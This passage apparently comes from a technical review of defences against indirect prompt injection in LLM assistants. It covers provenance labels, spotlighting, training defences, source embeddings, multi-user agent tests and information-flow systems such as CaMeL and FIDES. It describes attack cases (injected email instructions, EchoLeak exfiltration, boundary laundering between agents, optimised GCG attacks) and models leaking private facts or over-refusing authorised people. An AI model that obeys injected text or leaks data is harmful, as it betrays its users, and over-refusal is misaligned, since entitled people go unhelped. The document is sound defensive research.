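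The standard at first mostly covered formats such as photographs and video. Version 2.3 added support for unstructured text, so plain text documents can carry manifests, "which show a file's history" (C2PA, 2026). Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers version 2.4, which has three methods for text. A program can append the manifest to plain text as invisible characters, put the manifest or a link to it in a marked block inside a comment or a file's opening section, or attach it to the head of a web page.

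Signing the whole of message 3 would not reveal that Bob wrote the quotation, because the signature would cover Charlie's sentence and Bob's text together, and C2PA rejects signatures that carry more than one credential. It wouldn't establish that Charlie wrote the message either. A valid manifest lets a reader attribute its claim to the software that generated it, which here is the mail program. Version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, stopped using the term "actor" for people and organisations and removed identified humans from the details attached to each statement. A manifest can still record that a human entered some information, but the standard no longer has a field for identifying that person. This is reasonable for photographs, where people mainly want to know whether the image came from a camera or an image generator, but in a comment thread the most important fact is who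 wrote each comment.

A company could build part of what is missing, because the standard lets organisations define their own kinds of statement and a statement can apply to a range of text. One of the specification's examples marks a paragraph in a Word file as edited by an AI assistant. A mail program could use the same feature to mark Bob's quoted text and name him as its author. It could also list his original message as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for an earlier file used in a new one.

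The signature would then protect the label from tampering, but the label would be only as accurate as the mail program's information. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) make this point about a signed document format from their own company, AlphaBitCore: "A signature records what was issued; it does not make every statement true." They recalculated the hashes in four of their packages, and the results matched. They note that this confirmed the files were consistent with their manifests, but not who had approved them or whether their contents were accurate. Signing an author's declaration about where material came from likewise doesn't verify the declaration.

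Copying also causes problems for credentials. The invisible characters go at the end of the text, so a person who copies one paragraph from the middle leaves them behind. If Charlie's program pasted all of Bob's signed message into a reply and then signed the reply, the text would contain two sets of invisible characters, which Encypher's software reports as an error. The mail program would have to remove Bob's credential from the text and store it as an ingredient of the new one. To do that, it would need to identify the quoted text, which current records don't mark.

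People who work on Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, have also objected to the invisible characters. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that C2PA's method violates the rules for variation selectors, which are valid characters that normally choose between different forms of the character before them. They wrote the document to start a discussion and made no formal proposal. They also concede that the method is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text.

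Attackers also hide text with invisible characters, so a cautious application may delete all such characters, including the credential, before it passes an email to a model. To avoid losing this information, the application could check the credential first, then remove it and store the result of the check in a separate field. The method is also bulky for short texts. It represents each byte with one of 256 invisible characters, so a 2,000-byte manifest would add about 2,000 characters to a comment that may be only one line long.

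Constable and Hadley suggest that the EU's AI Act may have made the scheme seem urgent, because it requires providers of AI systems to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. Marking AI-generated text would do little to stop an injection, however, because Bob could type his instruction by hand and Charlie might have an AI draft an honest reply.

Within a single workplace platform, ordinary database fields for who wrote a passage, who inserted it and where it came from would be simpler than signatures, because the platform already controls the storage. Signed records become more useful when text moves from one company's software to another's and the recipient has no other reason to trust the recorded origin.

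### Identity and trust

An application can trust the wrong text even when a label correctly identifies the account that added it. If someone steals a user's password, the platform will record the user as the author of every comment the thief writes, and mail the thief sends from the account will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The user can also add malicious instructions unknowingly, by pasting in a passage that hides them.

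Trust also depends on the subject. Bob knows the delivery date better than anyone at the company, so the AI feature should believe his message about deliveries but give it no authority over invoices. A single trust score for Bob would be either too high for invoices or too low for deliveries.

An assistant can also trace a value to its source and still be wrong to act on it. She and colleagues built a tool that checks whether each detail of an assistant's proposed action has traceable support in the user's request or the results of earlier tool calls. They designed it to catch accidental errors, such as sending money when the user asked to request it. But once a tool had fetched a stranger's email, an account number in that email would have traceable support too. To guard against an attacker, the check would also need to cover who supplied the number and what that person was entitled to decide.

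A label should record facts about a passage's origin, such as the account, the time, the source and the person who inserted it. A separate policy can then set how a model should read passages with that label, or what other software should let them influence. It is especially useful to record which text is the user's own request, and this is usually easy because the request arrives through its own input box. Applications can still get this wrong, as GitHub's Codespaces did when it presented a stranger's issue to Copilot as the developer's request.

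Storing the facts separately from the policy also lets a company correct mistakes later. Suppose it learns on Friday that an intruder has controlled Charlie's account since Tuesday. If its systems stored the account, the time and the links between texts, a program could find everything written from the account since Tuesday, along with quotations of it in other people's replies and AI summaries of it that Alice saved under her own name. With only the word "trusted" stored beside each passage, staff would have to search for the damage by hand.

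## Teaching models to use provenance labels

A model can use a stored provenance label only if the application includes it in the model's input. The simplest way is to write the label as text, for example by marking the start and end of an outsider's email. The application can instead supply a source number for every token, but this requires modifying and retraining the model to use those numbers.

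### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to mark outside text, which they developed at Microsoft:

- **Delimiting:** the application puts a mark before and after the text.
- **Datamarking:** it replaces the spaces between words with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
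- **Encoding:** it rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

In each case, the developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested the marks on 1,000 synthetic documents. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Delimiters only halved the original rate, and an attacker who learns the developer's prompt can write a false closing mark, so the researchers advised against them. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language tasks, but encoding lowered them badly. The more capable GPT-4 handled most encoded tasks well.

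All the attacks in that test were variations on a simple demand that the model reply with a single keyword. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat spotlighting, and people in their contest found 265 successful attacks against it. But they describe the version they attacked as using delimiters, the weakest of the three methods, so their result does not show how datamarking or encoding would have done. *RAISED* (2026), a paper about training AI agents to resist injections, also uses the delimiting version as a comparison. A new defence reported to beat "spotlighting" may therefore have beaten only its weakest form.

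Google tried a version on email that inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking the attack's key phrases into unfamiliar tokens, and would probably fail in some languages. The markers may therefore have made the injected instructions harder to recognise without doing much to show the model where they came from.

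### Separate channels for instructions and data

Training can teach a model to treat marked text differently. *StruQ* (2024) puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, removes any imitation of the section markers from the data, and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction section. On a Llama model, this cut the success rate of one automated attack from 97% to 9%. The success rate of GCG, which uses a model's internal calculations to improve an injection token by token, fell only from 97% to 58%.

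A successor, *SecAlign* (2024), trains the model to prefer answers to the real request over answers to the injected one. It stopped several simple attacks completely, including translated ones. Both methods did much worse in later tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a wider range of tasks and found that GCG succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ and 72% against SecAlign on one benchmark. On another, adapting GCG to the defences raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports a 57.5% success rate against a Llama model with SecAlign, using an attack designed around the model's attention.

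These attackers had full access to the model. The sender of an email would normally have that access only if the company ran a model that anyone can download.

### Source embeddings

A section marker is a token that the model has to detect and interpret, whereas a source embedding changes the vector that represents each token, based on where the token came from. An attacker can't imitate a source embedding by typing, because the application sets the source separately from the words.

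Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, compare two ways to do this. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to every data token. Their own method, ASIDE, divides each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The word "delete" then has one vector in the user's instruction and another in an email.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. Compared with models that had only section markers and an explanatory prompt, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injected texts. On a harder set, it lowered the rate from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the benefit varied widely by model. The rate fell from 47% to 8% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

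ISE was barely better than the markers alone. To find out why, Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify data tokens from the model's internal activity. The classifier was perfectly accurate at the first layer with both ISE and ASIDE. With ISE, its accuracy fell in later layers to about what it was with an ordinary model, which means that much of the added information about the source had been lost. ASIDE kept more of that information. Neither method limits how much the model takes in from data, so both depend on the model having learned to treat data properly.

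### Provenance-Aware Transformers

The Provenance-Aware Transformers of Zhang and colleagues do limit it. The application assigns every token to one of four classes:

- **Operator:** the developer's standing instructions.
- **Assistant:** text that the model itself has generated.
- **User:** the user's request and any other content that the company permits.
- **Untrusted:** outside content that may contain an injection.

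Like ISE, the modified model adds a learned vector for the class to each token's vector:

x = token vector + α × class vector

The model also learns α, which keeps the class vector from becoming too faint when a later step rescales the sum. The larger change is to attention, which ordinarily has no term for the source. The score for each pair of tokens becomes

q·k / √d + B[source of query, source of key]

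B is a table of 16 numbers, one for each combination of classes, and every layer uses the same table. At the start of the second training stage, 14 entries are zero. The other two are a large negative number, −δ, which applies when an assistant or user token attends to an untrusted token. Training then adjusts the table.

The penalty for assistant tokens limits what the answer can draw directly from untrusted text. The penalty for user tokens closes an indirect route, in which an untrusted instruction reaches the answer through the user's text. The operator's text needs no penalty because it comes first, and tokens attend only to what precedes them. An application that repeated the operator's instructions after the outside text would need a penalty for the repeated text too.

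The model turns scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score, so the penalty divides an untrusted token's weight by e^δ before the weights are scaled to add up to one. Suppose that a context contains equal amounts of permitted and untrusted text, and both match the query equally well. Without a penalty, each gets half of the attention. If δ is 3, the untrusted half gets

e^−3 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.047

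or 4.7%. If δ is 10, it gets 0.0045%. Zhang and colleagues do not publish their value, but they describe the penalty as strongly suppressive. They also call the result a guarantee, which goes too far, because a sufficiently high match score can outweigh any finite penalty.

### Training and results

The first training stage uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. It adapts the model to the new components and teaches it to represent the operator and the user differently.

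The second stage uses 60,200 examples to teach the model to resist injections. For many of these, Claude wrote a short document and then a correct answer to a task about it. Zhang and colleagues made two versions of each example, one with a clean document and one with an instruction injected at a random position. The correct answer was the same for both.

They trained four small open models this way. The table gives the attack success rates for LLaMA-3-8B, the main one. The SEP test resembles the training data, and the next three tests come from other sources. GCG and NeuExe are programs that optimised their injections with full access to the model.

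| Test | Original model | Same training, no source components | Full method | Full method, attention penalty switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 32.5% | 0.80% | 0.69% | 72.0% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.32% | 0.03% | 77.8% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.62% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.33% | 0% | 67.6% |
| GCG | 50.7% | 3.19% | 1.44% | Not reported |
| NeuExe | 48.4% | 19.69% | 1.56% | Not reported |

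Most of the improvement on the first four tests came from the training examples, since the model without source components also did well. Those components mattered more on unfamiliar attacks and against NeuExe. With another model, Mistral-7B, the attack success rate on PI-Attack was 17.77% after training alone and 0.03% with the full method.

The last column suggests that the attention penalty provides nearly all the protection from the new components. Without it, the model was more vulnerable than the original, even though it still had the class vectors. But Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty from a finished model that had learned to rely on it. A model trained without the penalty might have made better use of the class vectors.

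The zeros are less certain than they look. The percentages for DataSentinel are consistent with a test of only 58 hostile examples, and a model with a true failure rate of 5% would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. Zhang and colleagues also used existing attack programs, GCG and NeuExe, to find injections that would work across many inputs. Attacks tailored to one input, or designed by people who knew how the defence worked, might do better.

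To measure usefulness, Zhang and colleagues gave the original and modified models 805 general requests and had Claude Sonnet 5 choose the better answer. After a correction for length, it chose the modified model's answer 48.8% of the time for LLaMA-3-8B, 49.5% for SmolLM2-360M, 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% for Mistral-7B. Skipping the first training stage reduced LLaMA's figure to 28.7% but hardly changed its resistance to attacks, so this stage mainly preserves general ability.

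### The labels used in the tests

These results depend on labels that a workplace application would not have. In the training data, only the injected passage is labelled untrusted, and the document around it keeps the permitted label. The SEP test uses examples held out from the same data, so they are labelled the same way. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the labels for PI-Attack, DataSentinel and Math-Tutor. In a further test, they put requests for harmful content in the untrusted class and left the original task in the other classes, which suggests that they used the same pattern throughout.

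A real application may be able to identify an email as external, but it can't pick out the hostile sentence. If it could, it could delete that sentence. In the training examples, deleting the untrusted passage would leave exactly the clean document for which Claude wrote the correct answer. Ordinary software could therefore provide the same protection on such examples without modifying the model. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their method with deletion.

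Labelling the whole email as untrusted is realistic, but the penalty then applies to everything in it, including the information that Zhang and colleagues meant to let through. They acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content in the untrusted class as much as it suppresses injections.

If an application labelled all of Bob's text in the earlier delivery thread as untrusted, a strong penalty would hide his delivery date along with his injected instruction. A summary could then report that the warehouse has room but not when the delivery is due. Alice's question about whether there is room "that day" would also be harder for the model to interpret, because it could hardly attend to Bob's text when processing hers. If the application labelled Bob's text as permitted, the summary could include the date, but the penalty would no longer limit his instruction.

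The problem is worse for a classifier or router. A customer's support ticket is entirely outside text, so a strong penalty would leave the model almost nothing to label or route.

The published results would not reveal this loss. A model that couldn't read the document would rarely give the attacker's answer, so its attack success rate could also be close to zero. The usefulness test consists of general requests, not emails or tickets from strangers. ASIDE's tests are closer to workplace use in this respect, because Zverev and colleagues labelled the whole data section and still expected the model to work with it. Their attack success rates were higher, but an email program could supply the labels they used.

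The attention penalty fits some cases better, such as EchoLeak, where a search returned a stranger's email alongside the company's own files. The assistant could probably have answered an employee's question about staff onboarding well without that email. But an application that labelled the email correctly could also have left it out of the context, as Microsoft's planned block on external mail would.

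Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing outside documents into trusted and untrusted classes, or combining a milder penalty with a detector that flags suspicious passages. The first option would help with documents from a reliable supplier until someone took over the supplier's account. The second would reintroduce the detector's mistakes, although a missed attack would have less influence than in an ordinary model. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of 1 would leave the untrusted half with about 27% of the attention. That might be enough for the model to write a summary, but nobody has tested whether it would also be enough for an attack to succeed.

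Every version also relies on the application to label text correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can't change a token's class by rewording the text. However, forwarding or pasting text can still hide its source. A summary the assistant wrote earlier can also hide the source, because the model's own text carries no penalty even when it repeats an outsider's instruction.

### Several people with different authority

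The four classes also put every employee in the same group. If a manager asks the assistant to publish a report and an intern asks it to wait, both requests have the user label. An application could add more classes, but B only controls how much attention text receives, so it can't encode a rule that the assistant should believe Bob about deliveries but ignore him about invoices.

Current models receive little help with such distinctions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that the usual chat format has only one role for users. An application that serves several people has to combine their messages under that role and write each name as text. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models this way on three kinds of simulated office task:

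- **Conflicting requests:** the assistant decides whose instructions to follow, given each person's authority, and then carries them out.
- **Access control:** it answers questions about confidential information from authorised people and refuses everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission.
- **Meetings:** it finds a time that suits everyone, asking for missing information where necessary.

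The table shows scores out of 100 for the model with the best average, three other recent models and the weakest one. The score for choosing requests counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised people | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
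| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models usually recognised whose request took priority, but they carried out instructions less accurately when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 when people's requests agreed to 86.8 when they conflicted. It protected information almost perfectly, but in doing so it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score dropped from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test could miss the problem.

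Yang and colleagues also gave four models a verified list of each person's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This is close to giving the model accurate provenance labels as text. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini were small enough that they could be due to chance. In another test, the researchers told the models that authority did not follow job titles and gave the most junior title the highest authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than when titles and authority matched, which suggests that it partly relied on titles to judge authority. The other three models hardly changed.

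Everyone in these tests is a user with some right to ask the assistant for things. A commenter often has no such right, so the scores may be weak evidence of whether a model would obey an injected comment. They do show that a model can have accurate information about who is speaking and still fail to act on it correctly.

A model also has to keep track of who will read its answer. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 562 synthetic group chats among coworkers in teams of 20. Nobody in the chats tries to attack the assistant, which speaks for one employee and has notes about that person, including private matters such as a health condition. A coworker asks an ordinary work question, and the assistant has to use the employee's preferences without revealing the private reason for them.

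By default, Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed private information in 39% of the chats and GPT-5.5 in 49%. The open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did so in 58% to 69%. Language models generated the chats and judged the answers. The employee had not given permission, so any disclosure counted as a leak. For both reasons, the rates may not match those in a real office.

Ruzzetti and colleagues compared models' group and private replies after telling the models explicitly who should not receive the information. GPT-5.5 still leaked it in 26.7% of group replies and 14.2% of private ones, and Gemini did so in 23.5% and 9.9%. Six of the seven models leaked more in group replies. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in more than 60% of both group and private replies.

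A strict privacy prompt reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate from a default of 49% to 9.3%, but the share of answers that used the employee's preferences also fell, from 82% to 66%. Gemini showed a similar trade-off, while the open models still leaked in more than half of the chats.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then asked the models separately who was in each conversation, who already knew the private fact, and whether it was appropriate to share it with one person or the whole group. The Llama models often lost track of the participants, so clearer labels might help them. The stronger models rarely made that mistake. Some of their leaks came from misjudging what the whole group should know, and others happened even though the model had answered every question correctly. Better labels would probably do little to prevent the second kind, because the model already had the information it needed.

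## Enforcing provenance outside the model

A model can correctly identify who wrote a passage and still act on the wrong person's words. A company can let the model request any action but use ordinary code to control whether it is carried out. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured requests and execution separately. They gave models tasks with a protected action, such as paying an expense claim, along with an invalid proof of approval. Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. A program that checked each proof before carrying out the action blocked all of these requests.

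The zero is expected, since the program rejects every invalid proof by design. Moving the decision out of the model is appealing because an attacker can't get past a signature check with better wording. Information flow control applies the same approach to text, using ordinary code to enforce rules on what data with a given label may influence or where it may go.

### The lowest-trust rule

The basic rule is that anything a model writes takes the lowest trust level among its inputs:

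trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

A policy sets the trust level that each action requires, and a program compares that level with the trust level of the model's output before the action runs. As with the labels on AI summaries, the program has to assume that the least trusted passage the model read affected the whole output.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a finer version with two lists of people. One list names everyone who may have written part of a text, and the other names everyone who may read it. When a model combines texts x and y,

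writers(output) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(output) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the earlier example, Alice, Charlie and their supplier Bob may all read the delivery schedule, but only Alice and Charlie may read the budget. Suppose Bob wrote the schedule and Alice wrote the budget. A draft that uses both documents has Alice and Bob as possible writers, and only Alice and Charlie may read it.

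A policy on consequential actions would stop the assistant from making a payment based on this draft, because Bob may have influenced it. A policy on confidentiality would stop the assistant from sending the draft to Bob, because he is not on the list of readers. This second check resembles participant-aware access control, but it happens when the assistant sends a message instead of when it retrieves a document. Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality policy alone does not prevent prompt injection. Bob could still steer the assistant into sending Charlie something misleading.

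### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes the assistant's plan before any model reads outside text. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted material. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise Bob's latest email and send the summary to Charlie. Based on the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends it, the request would go through these steps:

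1. A planning model reads Alice's request, but no emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the result to Charlie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches Bob's email and stores it as a variable, with a tag that records its origin and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary. The interpreter stores the summary as another tagged variable, which the planning model never sees.
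4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tags against the company's rules for sending email.

If Bob's email tells an AI assistant to approve his invoice, the assistant won't, because its program has no step for approving invoices and the second model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside text may determine which planned branch the program follows, but it can't create a new one.

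The fixed plan does not protect the contents of each step, so Bob's text could still make the summary false. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from Bob's email, he could also have chosen who received the summary. The policy check in step 4 is meant to catch that kind of misuse.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated accounts for office work, travel, banking and Slack. They adapted it so that several agents pass work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The researchers had set no policies, so the reduction came from separating planning from reading, without the checks in step 4.

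Those checks can reduce the share of tasks a system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policies halved that share on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found ways for private information to leak undetected by CaMeL's tracking, which has no formal proof of soundness.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, using both newly generated attacks and a fixed set. On the most natural reading of its results, the models completed between 26% and 53% of ordinary tasks, and fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded. GPT-4o mini completed 26% of the tasks with CaMeL and 67% without a defence. The new attacks succeeded hardly more often than the fixed ones, which is plausible because CaMeL does not try to recognise hostile wording.

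### What a fixed plan cannot do

A planner can't write a complete program for a request such as "read my to-do list and pay the bills on it", because the payments depend on what the list contains. *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Its system also plans first, but lets the agent add steps during the run if those steps only read information.

Even a read-only step can leak private data, because the address of a web page it fetches can contain that data, as the image address did in EchoLeak.

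An and colleagues argue that users should avoid asking an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because an attacker's instructions then look like part of the request. This advice is sensible for someone with a to-do list but of little use to a service desk, which has to act on strangers' requests.

The attacker may also want an action that is already in the plan. If Alice asks the assistant to pay for an order, hostile text only has to change the account number. An and colleagues have the application falsely report that it has carried out the injected instruction, so that the model returns to the user's task. This again relies on the model's behaviour. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the company's own supplier records would be a stronger defence, but someone has to write it and keep the records correct.

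CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and the third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

The first two agents to handle the injected text kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted because the coordinator was its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the injected instruction and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". A triage bot that describes a customer's ticket to a refund bot could create the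 same problem.

The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. With this change, the attack success rate in the benchmark fell from 0.2% to 0.0%. The agents also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

### FIDES and labels that follow a run

Costa and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses each step during the run, so it can react to earlier results. FIDES tracks the trust level of everything the planner has seen and tries to keep that level from falling.

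Suppose Alice asks the assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar:

1. The planner asks to read the emails.
2. FIDES fetches them and compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. It stores the untrusted fields, such as the body, in variables and shows the planner only their names. Trusted fields remain visible.
3. The planner sends the hidden text to an isolated model, which has no tools, and asks whether it contains a meeting request. Software restricts the answer to yes or no.
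4. The planner looks at the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner asks to create a calendar entry from that variable, still without seeing the email.
6. FIDES checks the labels on the request and on its contents before it creates the entry.

Labelling the request separately from its contents allows fairly precise rules. A company could require that a message's recipient come from trusted text, while allowing the body to quote an untrusted web page. Under that rule, Bob could influence the wording of an email to Charlie but not redirect it.

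Under its policies, FIDES guarantees that untrusted text can't directly cause a forbidden action and that private text can't go directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The guarantee doesn't cover indirect leaks. For example, if the assistant sends an email only when a private balance is above a certain amount, anyone who sees whether the email was sent learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block most useful sequences of actions.

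The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and included a basic planner for comparison, which puts everything it reads straight into the conversation. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful injections in a separate test.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
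| Basic planner, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Basic planner with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both had policy checks. A company that currently has no such checks would compare FIDES with the unprotected planner, and in that comparison the average share of tasks completed falls from about 84% to 50%. GPT-4o's mistakes with variables caused some of this drop. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the drop is probably smaller today, but we can't tell from these results how much smaller.

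The zeros depend on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful injections against FIDES with checks and 20 against the basic planner with checks. Costa and colleagues examined such cases and discounted them because the policy had actually blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack had changed some text without changing the assistant's actions or revealing private data. The last reason makes sense for a system that protects actions, but an attacker targeting a summariser may only want to change its text.

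The test also gave FIDES unusually good labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, which meant no injection could arrive under a trusted label. In an office, an injection could get a trusted label if it were inside a quotation that the software credits to the employee who forwarded it. Every later check would then use the wrong label.

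### Authorisation and the origin of material

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the way an assistant works. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead describe a gate between an existing agent and its tools. They connected it to three agent programs without changing their code. The gate checks who authorised an action and, separately, where the material in the action came from.

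AGATE accepts authorisation only from the operator's settings or from an approval event in the software that runs the agent, so nothing written in an email or document counts as approval. Each approval covers one exact set of parameters, and a changed recipient requires a new one. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

In one scenario, a planted memory file falsely claimed that the user had given permanent permission for refunds. AGATE blocked the refund request when the operator had authorised no tools in advance. When the operator had broadly authorised the refund tool, the request needed no separate approval, so only the check on the material's origin could stop it.

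That origin check is weaker than the labels in FIDES. AGATE records short fragments of the text an agent reads and searches for them in what the agent later tries to send or write, so it can miss text that has been reworded, as in a summary. In a test with a simulated tool for permanently deleting emails, the check blocked one request, the agent rewrote the request's parameters, and a later request got through. FIDES would have kept the label on a variable however a model reworded its contents.

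Matching text also causes false alarms, because ordinary work often involves copying. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one request. The researchers attributed five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of content and two to mistaken matches on file names. The remaining one correctly applied a configured rule. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, and an agent may sometimes have found another way to finish.

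Most of the paper's 153 attack-chain records document what agents did under attack without AGATE, so they reveal little about how many attacks it stops. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also ran AGATE 252 times on 63 scenarios, but on one of the two platforms it could record problems but not block anything. The evidence shows that a gate of this kind can work with existing agents, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with those of CaMeL or FIDES.

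### Permitted actions that are still mistakes

An assistant can follow every information-flow rule and still do something unwise. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the assistant to change their password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description from the planner, so the planner based its decision on the amount alone and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed the change because no untrusted text had affected the decision.

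ProvenanceGuard, the tool by She and colleagues, addresses similar mistakes. For each proposed action, it checks whether the chosen tool fits the task, whether values such as names and amounts have a source, and whether the user's request allows only one reasonable action. If any check fails, it blocks the action.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asked a model to judge the action, and averaged the results over 11 models. On Agent-SafetyBench, ProvenanceGuard let through 2.1% of mistaken runs, compared with 44.3% for the prompt. That set consisted largely of requests too vague to act on, such as "handle it", so the 2.1% mainly shows that the tool is good at detecting when an assistant should ask a question. The difference was smaller on WorkBench, where ProvenanceGuard let through 18.7% of mistaken runs and the prompt 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted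 fewer of the successful WorkBench runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%.

Neither benchmark result measures resistance to hostile text, which can itself contain the apparent support for an action. ProvenanceGuard's checks also use a language model, called an average of 3.6 times per case, so an injection might influence the checker too. A company could run ProvenanceGuard alongside flow rules to catch errors that no attacker caused, but it can't replace those rules.

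### Applying the rule to summaries

Under the lowest-trust rule, the whole summary of a thread with one outsider is low-trust. In the four-message delivery thread, even the sentence about warehouse space is low-trust, although Charlie supplied the information. The assistant may still show Alice the summary, but the company's software should not accept it as grounds for approving an invoice, even after Alice saves it on an internal page.

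Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as inconsequential, so their standard policies check tool calls and let answers through. This default is risky for applications that display images or links. In EchoLeak, showing the answer was enough to send private data to the attacker, so an application should check the loading of an outside image as it would any other action.

Even with that precaution, flow rules can't ensure that a summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. The planner remains safe and the message goes to the right person, but it contains no useful information. A company could block any summary based on untrusted text, but then the assistant could not summarise a customer's email for a colleague.

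Better authentication has the same limit. In a test with one model, Zhu and colleagues found that a false claim could pass the signature check if it came with a valid proof from a compromised approver. Requiring two approvers makes this harder because an attacker has to compromise both, but the program still can't check whether the claim they endorsed is correct.

### Applying the rule to labels and queues

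A strict lowest-trust policy would stop most classifiers and routers from doing anything, because a customer's ticket is untrusted from the first word to the last. These features need an exception, and the size of their output provides a way to limit it. If software accepts only one of n answers, the attacker's influence on each answer is at most log₂(n) bits. For a router with five queues, that is

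log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits per ticket

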